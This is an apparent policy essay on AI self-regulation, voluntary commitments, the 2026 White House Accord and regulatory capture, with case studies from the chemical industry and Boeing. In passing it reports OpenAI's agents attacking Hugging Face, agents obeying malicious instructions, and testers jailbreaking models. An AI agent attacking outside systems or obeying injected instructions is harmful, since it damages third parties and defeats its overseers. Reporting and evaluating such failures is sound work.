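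If an industry avoids a law by regulating itself, companies that did nothing to help also benefit. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failed self-regulation often fall on the whole industry. Each company is therefore tempted to let the others do the work. This is probably a smaller problem among five developers than among hundreds, since everyone would notice if one stopped cooperating.

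Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe regulators in Japan and Europe who use the threat of stricter rules to get companies into voluntary programmes. Under a Mexican programme, companies certified as "clean" can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. In the United States, both rounds of testing agreements came while officials were considering something stricter. That timing is consistent with companies signing because of the threat, but doesn't prove that they did.

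Companies care about delay. A consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026) said Trump put off signing Executive Order 14409, whose draft had a 90-day review, after industry pushback.

A developer may have good reason to submit a model for testing but little reason to fix what the testers find. By the time it gets the results, it already has most of the benefits of taking part, and fixing a serious fault may mean a long delay. It also has little reason to count harm to other people unless they can sue or the news gets out. If a fault would cost strangers $1 billion and the developer $50 million in lost sales, a purely selfish developer would consider only the $50 million.

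### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and publishing reports on new models. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

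*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. All of the top four now have testing agreements with the centre. The fifth developer with an agreement, xAI, never signed the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

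The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper reports the average score as 17% in the summary and 22.9% in the results. The lower figure is probably right, because the higher one is possible only if at least one company got full marks, and none did.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without saying so. This is quite likely for the security of model weights, since describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Some high scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without audio or image models automatically got full marks.

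Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, by signing their 2024 memoranda with the centre. The researchers could see that the companies had signed, but not how much they then shared. By the same rule, Google and Microsoft would now gain that point too, raising each of their scores by about three percentage points. The rest of the scores are nearly two years old and are weak evidence of how these companies behave now.

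Wang and colleagues could not tell how much of the good behaviour the commitments had caused. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September, and they suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommended that future commitments be more precise, suit the companies signing them, and include a way for the public to check compliance.

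### When a promise becomes expensive

Competition can weaken a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic's pledge to pause shows. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

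A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, companies that may take less care will take the lead. But a pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic withdrew its promise openly rather than breaking it in secret, but that makes little difference to anyone who had been counting on the pause.

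Vague wording also makes a promise easier to keep on paper. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card (Google's version of a system card) about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. The 2023 commitments that both companies signed cover only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable defence, but Google's was weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models then available.

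The British institute has had similar trouble with access. At the summit in November 2023, leading developers endorsed government testing before release, but many had still not shared their newest models by the following April. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also released without British testing, though perhaps for a different reason, since the American government has reportedly asked for its own agencies to test first. Developers may now find it harder to satisfy both governments.

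Companies have also held models back when no law required it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had withheld its first Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns. Anthropic gave access to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies, and added 150 organisations in June, according to Fortune (2026). This restriction probably cost Anthropic less than withholding the model from everyone would have, because large companies are valuable customers.

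OpenAI went further in September, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which would have reduced the loss. It also had strong reasons to avoid another failure after its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer. That same week, a legal non-profit sued the company over the attack, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

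Both decisions are evidence that developers sometimes give up revenue for safety, but there is no public sign that the centre's tests or the 2023 commitments prompted either one. The companies chose when to stop and can resume whenever they want.

### The White House Accord

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up. He said the best way to do this was to regulate every American frontier developer, requiring transparency, outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to accepting such evaluators.

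About two weeks later, on 29 September, the White House produced a much milder agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the centre but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but had not announced testing agreements.

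The accord has four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

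The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies don't have to publish the audits and face no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Even the moral obligation is loosely worded. The companies "believe" that each developer "should" put the four layers in place. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States writes that a government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies make a firm "will" commitment only near the end, where they agree to meet regularly and set safety standards.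 The negotiator also considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

The law firm note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that those meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The accord says its measures could become law "over time". In October, Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ones.

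The companies made more specific commitments at a follow-up meeting with officials on 3 December, where SpaceX was listed in place of xAI. Besides the internal teams and external auditors due by the end of the year, they agreed to announce by 31 December how they would put their internal controls in place. According to CNA, they also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

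These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, because a journalist can ask on 1 January who its auditor is. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good, or what happened to its recommendations. The Super Intelligence Force also has to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can't enforce the accord, but it could use its power over deceptive advertising against a company that falsely claimed to have followed it.

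### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of chemical companies fell sharply during the decade, and in 1989 the American industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

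King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so they could follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. They also compared companies in the programme (130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996) with the rest of the industry.

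Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. Some calculations showed them improving more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That stricter method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not visibly reduce its members' emissions, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

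The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members' cuts sped up after the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. They warn that their models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, and that members may have done better on things the study did not measure, such as worker accidents.

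The association later tried to fix the programme's weaknesses. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it added outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that newer research seemed to show a positive effect. Later studies are less encouraging. Outside certification became compulsory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, reports no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

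The accord's auditors could run into the same problem. They check whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company can pass even if its controls were designed to be too weak. The centre has an advantage because it tests the model itself.

Other parts of the comparison are less certain. Six AI developers can watch each other more easily than 160 chemical companies can. But a chemical company that installed a filter a year late did not usually lose its market to a rival, while AI developers release competing models within weeks of each other. Toxic emissions are also fairly easy to count, and the law made companies report them. There is no equivalent public record of how dangerous each AI model is, so it would be almost impossible to do a study like King and Lenox's on the testing agreements.

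King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to regulate itself. According to a study they cite, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It had few members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

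King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company. The centre's staff are informed, at least about the models they test, but they can't penalise anyone. The Commerce Department can penalise developers, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, but a developer deciding whether to fix a fault can't know if a bad test result would lead the department to act.

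## What is regulatory capture, and how does it happen?

The people who know enough to judge an industry have often worked in it, depend on it for information, or hope for a job in it later. An industry can use these ties to make a public body serve it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this capture only if the industry deliberately and repeatedly gets its way at the public's expense. The book's definition covers both the law and how officials apply it, so capture can happen in a legislature or an agency, and it doesn't have to involve a crime.

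### Why a small industry can beat a large public

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea.

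Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often the least attractive, because newcomers can claim a share of it. He wrote that American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

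He tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so they had the most reason to want strict limits where rail journeys were short. States with longer rail journeys allowed heavier trucks, as did states with more trucks on farms and better roads. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

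The public puts up with such rules because each person loses very little. Suppose a rule earns five companies $20 million each and costs 100 million people $2 each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but each company can sensibly spend millions defending the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon to save $2. People in a group of 100 million are also far more tempted to leave the work to others than companies in a group of five.

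ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson. Stigler himself called it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can put more resources into politics. His second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave weak results, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, made the regulator a politician who needs support from several groups. In his model, support V falls as the price p rises, because customers are unhappy, and grows with the industry's profit π. The regulator chooses the price at which

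∂V/∂p + (∂V/∂π)(dπ/dp) = 0

The first term is the support lost among customers when the price rises slightly, and the second is the support gained from the industry. At the price that maximises the industry's profit, dπ/dp is zero, so a small price cut barely reduces profit but still pleases customers. The regulator therefore sets the price below the one the industry would choose.

A regulator that sometimes rules against an industry may still favour it. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. A monopolist would charge $60, and competition would bring the price down to $20. A regulator that values a dollar of profit as much as $2.50 of benefit to customers would set the price at $50. Compared with the monopoly price, the industry loses $100 and customers gain $450, but the price is still $30 above the competitive price.

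More than two groups can compete for a regulator's favour. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from schools, health care, lawyers and media companies, whose business AI threatens. Some of them might want stricter rules than the public interest requires. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later restated Stigler's thesis in less absolute terms and noted that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large companies.

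What the regulator knows plays little part in either model. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models an agency that sits between the legislature and a company. The legislature can't see how cheaply the company could operate, but the agency sometimes finds out, and then has evidence that it can hide but not forge. If the agency keeps quiet, the company can go on charging as though its costs were high.

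Let R be the company's gain from that silence, and k the value to an official of each dollar the company spends on favours. A favour such as a later job is an inefficient way to pay someone, so k is usually below one. To keep the official honest, the legislature has to make reporting worth at least kR to the official. If silence is worth $10 million to the company and k is 0.1, the reward for reporting must be worth at least $1 million. The legislature can also lower k by making favours harder to deliver, or lower R by changing the rules so that less money depends on the report. The danger is greatest when a secret is valuable and nobody outside the agency and the company could reveal it, as with an unpublished test result.

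### The routes to influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 about how AI companies influence American policy. The 17 interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, were with a congressional staffer, a former staffer, researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

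The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in nine. The status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in seven. Most experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

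These counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any policy. The sample was not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the first testing agreements of August 2024, so they can't be evidence about those agreements, but they can suggest which channels to examine.

**Lobbying** is the easiest route to see, because American lobbyists have to register. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in 2023. Much of the contact is less formal, such as the private meetings and dinners the experts described. If lobbying had captured a decision, one would expect to find a company's request, a meeting, and then a change in the text that officials couldn't justify on its merits.

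A mention of the company's views in an official document is much weaker evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. Agencies left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the times they cited a public comment. They often cite comments they reject, partly to protect themselves in court.

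**The exchange of staff**, or "revolving door", could lead to capture if officials hoping for a future job treat likely employers more gently than other companies. In a 2018 paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But officials can also impress future employers by being tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and their results mostly fitted this explanation.

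The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI policy. One mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first AI forum Schumer organised. Sequences like this make people suspicious, but this one doesn't show that Microsoft got the second seat because of the hire, or that the seat changed any policy.

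**Dependence on company information** is a particular problem in a fast-moving industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the outcome. A company can withhold a bad result, release only favourable examples, or send so much material that officials can't check it. One of Wei and colleagues' experts pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. One could detect this route to capture by comparing what the company knew with what it told the agency, and by asking whether the agency could have produced the same figures itself.

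Tran and colleagues looked for part of this route in public comments on federal AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and used AI models to extract and classify the sources cited in each comment. Government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

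This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence through public comments. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone capture regulators. But a citation count leaves out a company's unpublished data, which may be what officials most need, and anything the company tells them in private. Trade associations, which usually speak for industry too, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The finding is good evidence only about public comments.

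**Agenda-setting** happens before anyone drafts a rule. A company may persuade officials that some problems are urgent and others not worth discussing, or offer its own safety policy as the natural starting point for a law. Wei and colleagues' experts said companies often argued that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue over technical details, where officials were likely to lose. Possible signs of agenda-setting include questions that disappeared from the agenda without a public reason and official definitions that match a company's earlier proposals.

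In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched for such arguments in 100 news articles about the EU's negotiations over its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 cases and sorted them into 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common were attempts to avoid the law and attempts to control the narrative, especially by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. That argument was therefore common in coverage of those events, but the study doesn't show that it changed officials' decisions. Some people who make the argument also believe it for good reasons.

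**A shared outlook** is the hardest route to detect. James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis came to see the world as bankers did, because they identified with bankers, respected their status, and moved in the same circles. An official may then favour an industry sincerely, without expecting anything in return. In seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, people raised the status of technology executives and engineers as a concern in AI policy, but none suggested that regulators identified with the industry, as Kwak argues financial regulators did.

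One possible test is to give the same evidence to officials and to experts with no ties to the industry, and see whether the officials are consistently more lenient. Even if they are, they might be right. Carpenter and Moss also require that the companies deliberately set out to create the shared outlook and that it harms the public, so a general change in opinion doesn't count as capture.

### What would prove capture?

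In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and would favour the railways more over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it is evidence only of what one interested party predicted, not of what the commission later did.

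They ask anyone who alleges capture to establish the following:

- **The public interest.** The accuser has to say what the public interest is in the particular case, in terms specific enough for someone else to prove wrong.
- **A shift in policy.** The law, or its enforcement, has to have moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- **Action and intent.** The industry has to have pursued the shift deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

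A benefit to industry or a motive to influence the regulator is not enough to show regulatory capture. Good regulation can also be profitable for some companies, and nearly every regulated company has such a motive.

Critics can fairly object that this standard misses real cases. Lobbyists rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, and most probably have no such intent. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues ran into this problem when their experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Their own, looser definition requires industry influence and a result contrary to the public interest, but not proof of intent.

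Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some cases, but think that false accusations of capture are currently the bigger problem. Their best American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes. Stigler wrote that it had not allowed a single new major airline to start since 1938. Even here, Carpenter and Moss think there is incomplete evidence that the airlines' efforts caused the policy.

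They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture by asking whether the public would be better off without the regulation. Suppose a rule would produce $100 million a year in net benefits without industry influence. If that influence reduces the benefits to $40 million, the capture is weak, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the rule instead costs the public a net $10 million a year, the capture is strong, and it may be better to abolish or replace the rule. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some weak capture and that strong capture is far less common.

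Stigler worried mostly about rules that protect established companies from competition. Carpenter and Moss think recent complaints more often concern what they call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study were also more worried about weak or absent AI rules than about excessive ones.

Friendly contact between officials and companies does not prove capture, whether strong or weak. Both kinds depend on the effect on the public, and contact can give officials information that improves their decisions. By this standard, capture would be weak even if an official acted entirely in an industry's interest, as long as the rules still did more good than harm. An official hostile to the industry could also be captured, if a company's threat to sue made the agency drop a rule.

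### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor led flight software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing.

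Congress has let the FAA delegate certification work since the 1950s, because the agency could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Engineers at the manufacturer check the design on the FAA's behalf. These engineers used to deal directly with the FAA, but under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, overseen by an FAA office with a little over 40 staff.

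The FAA usually does more of the certification work itself at the start of a project and delegates more to the manufacturer as it gains confidence. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016.

Official inquiries give the most thorough account of the FAA's dependence on company information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, a result the pilot judged "catastrophic". Some of the Boeing engineers who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the company did not tell the agency. A 2019 international review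 of the certification concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

The committee also found evidence of intent. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training, and decided to avoid that description outside the company. This resembles agenda-setting, because the description affected how closely the FAA would examine MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

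Some evidence suggests that FAA managers shared Boeing's outlook. The committee found that they had sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists, including in a dispute, unrelated to the crashes, about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The inspector general had reported in 2012 that FAA managers did not always support staff who tried to hold Boeing to account. But managers can overrule specialists because they weigh cost and risk differently, and the inquiries couldn't establish whether these managers had come to think like Boeing.

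The evidence on lobbying and on staff moving between the FAA and industry is weaker. Boeing and its trade association lobbied for a law that expanded delegation, but Trump signed it in October 2018, 19 months after the FAA had certified the plane. One senior FAA safety official had managed the agency's Seattle office and then worked for the trade association, but he returned to the FAA in 2017, also after the certification. None of the main inquiries showed that lobbying or the promise of a job had secured a decision about MCAS.

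Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is easy to meet, because the law requires the FAA to give safety the highest priority. The agency also certified a dangerous design, and Boeing deliberately withheld information that might have prevented the certification. But a company can deceive an agency into a mistake even if the agency doesn't generally favour that company. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and supported delegation. However, the growth of delegation and the repeated decisions against the FAA's own specialists suggest more than a single deception. I think the case for corrosive capture is good, though a defender of the FAA could still dispute it.

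If it was capture, it was almost certainly weak. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, and few passengers would have been safer without the FAA. Congress kept the agency and its system of delegation, and in December 2020 it gave the FAA more control over the company engineers who act on its behalf.

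## Has the testing centre been captured?

The centre can't approve a model or write a binding rule, so a company that captured it would benefit in less obvious ways. The centre's staff might soften a finding, pick tests that suit the company's models, or keep quiet about a serious fault. The centre could also serve industry while doing honest work, if companies used its existence to argue against a stronger law. Such lobbying usually leaves some public trace, but outsiders can look for signs of biased testing or reporting only in the centre's published reports, its staffing and its dependence on companies.

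### Access that companies can withdraw

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The centre's staff wanted to measure the most each model could do, so they used versions of the American models without the system-level safeguards, or filters, that developers put around the public versions. They reached the American models through cloud services. They didn't need anyone's permission to use GLM-5.2, which they downloaded from a public website and ran on the centre's own cloud servers.

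If OpenAI stopped cooperating, the centre could probably still test its public models as a customer, but the models' safeguards would block many of the most important questions, and the centre would have no access before release. It could keep testing Chinese models as long as their developers published the weights. The centre therefore risks losing access when it criticises an American developer, but risks very little when it criticises a Chinese one. There is no public record of a company threatening to withdraw, but staff who know they could lose access may hold back criticism without being threatened.

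The centre depends less on developers than the Federal Aviation Administration depends on Boeing, because the centre runs its own tests. A developer can refuse to supply a model, or supply a less capable version, but it can't hide a result that the centre's staff obtained.

### Directors and staff

People have moved between the centre and the developers in both directions. Paul Christiano, the institute's first head of AI safety, had led a research team at OpenAI. To take the job in 2024, he gave up a seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year.

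Kelly's move is the kind that worries critics of the revolving door. But in November 2024, while she was in charge, the institute reported how easily its testers had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is probably the least flattering report the centre has published on an American model. It is evidence against the idea that she protected the company, although nobody outside the institute knows what the staff left out.

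In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware, and was out after four days. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department said it "decided to move in a different direction" before he had finished the joining process. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

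If officials were worried about a conflict of interest, Burns had already dealt with much of it by giving up the shares. No objection to his time at OpenAI appears in any of these accounts. The dispute with Anthropic is therefore a better explanation than a general rule against hiring from industry.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had no obvious ties to a developer. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* lists earlier posts at the Energy Department's Office of Science, the White House science office and the Office of Naval Research. In June, after the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fall held talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited by Financial Express. The head of a testing body with no enforcement powers was therefore helping to settle an enforcement dispute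 with a company that the body tests. Such contact could make a tester more lenient or give it more influence over the company.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had announced him simply as the next director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said the centre still lacked a permanent leader. This probably weakens the centre, which might suit a company that wanted lax testing, but there is no sign that any company asked for the turnover.

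### What companies have asked for

Industry's influence is easier to see in the debate over what the centre is for. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share access and knowledge with the federal government in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI suggested that the Commerce Department oversee the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, which would give companies a single point of contact with the government.

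Three months later Lutnick relaunched the institute as industry's primary point of contact for testing. The resemblance is close and may be a sign of agenda-setting. But an administration that already wanted less regulation could easily have had the same idea, and Lutnick's statement offered companies no relief from state law.

In August 2025 OpenAI made a similar request to California, asking Governor Newsom to treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they had a safety agreement with the relevant federal agency (in practice, the centre) or had signed the EU's code of practice. If he had agreed, a company could have met a public legal duty by signing a document whose terms are secret. The following month Newsom signed SB 53 without that exemption.

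Attempts to override state law also failed in the Senate that summer, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. So at least one company has tried to use the centre to prevent stronger laws, but it has not succeeded in the states. Congress has passed no comparable law, but there are many possible reasons for that.

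OpenAI has also asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, in a policy blueprint published in June 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. A company that wanted a weak tester would be unlikely to ask for this. But the request also fits well with OpenAI's 2025 proposals, because a company offering federal testing in place of state law needs a tester that legislators take seriously.

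Developers don't all have the same plan for oversight. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. The centre is already responsible for setting technical standards and evaluating models, so such a body might compete with it.

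### The DeepSeek evaluations

In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies.

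The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that GPT-5 mini was 35% cheaper on average for the same results.

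Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This was almost exactly the conclusion that his own testers warned against. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the centre wrote that including a model did not imply endorsement or superiority, and that its measurements had known limitations.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "hit piece" that protected American companies. He makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that the centre had found no backdoors or spyware, used private benchmarks that nobody could check, and tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. He also accused it of counting downloads as a security risk, although running a downloaded model on your own computer sends no data to China.

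His point about downloads is correct but limited, because a model that obeys a hidden malicious instruction is dangerous wherever it runs. He also complained that the centre had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama. The American group included one open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one is too few to separate the effects of a model being Chinese from those of it being open. His objection about American bias is harder to answer, and it applies more to the choice of questions than to the accuracy of the scores.

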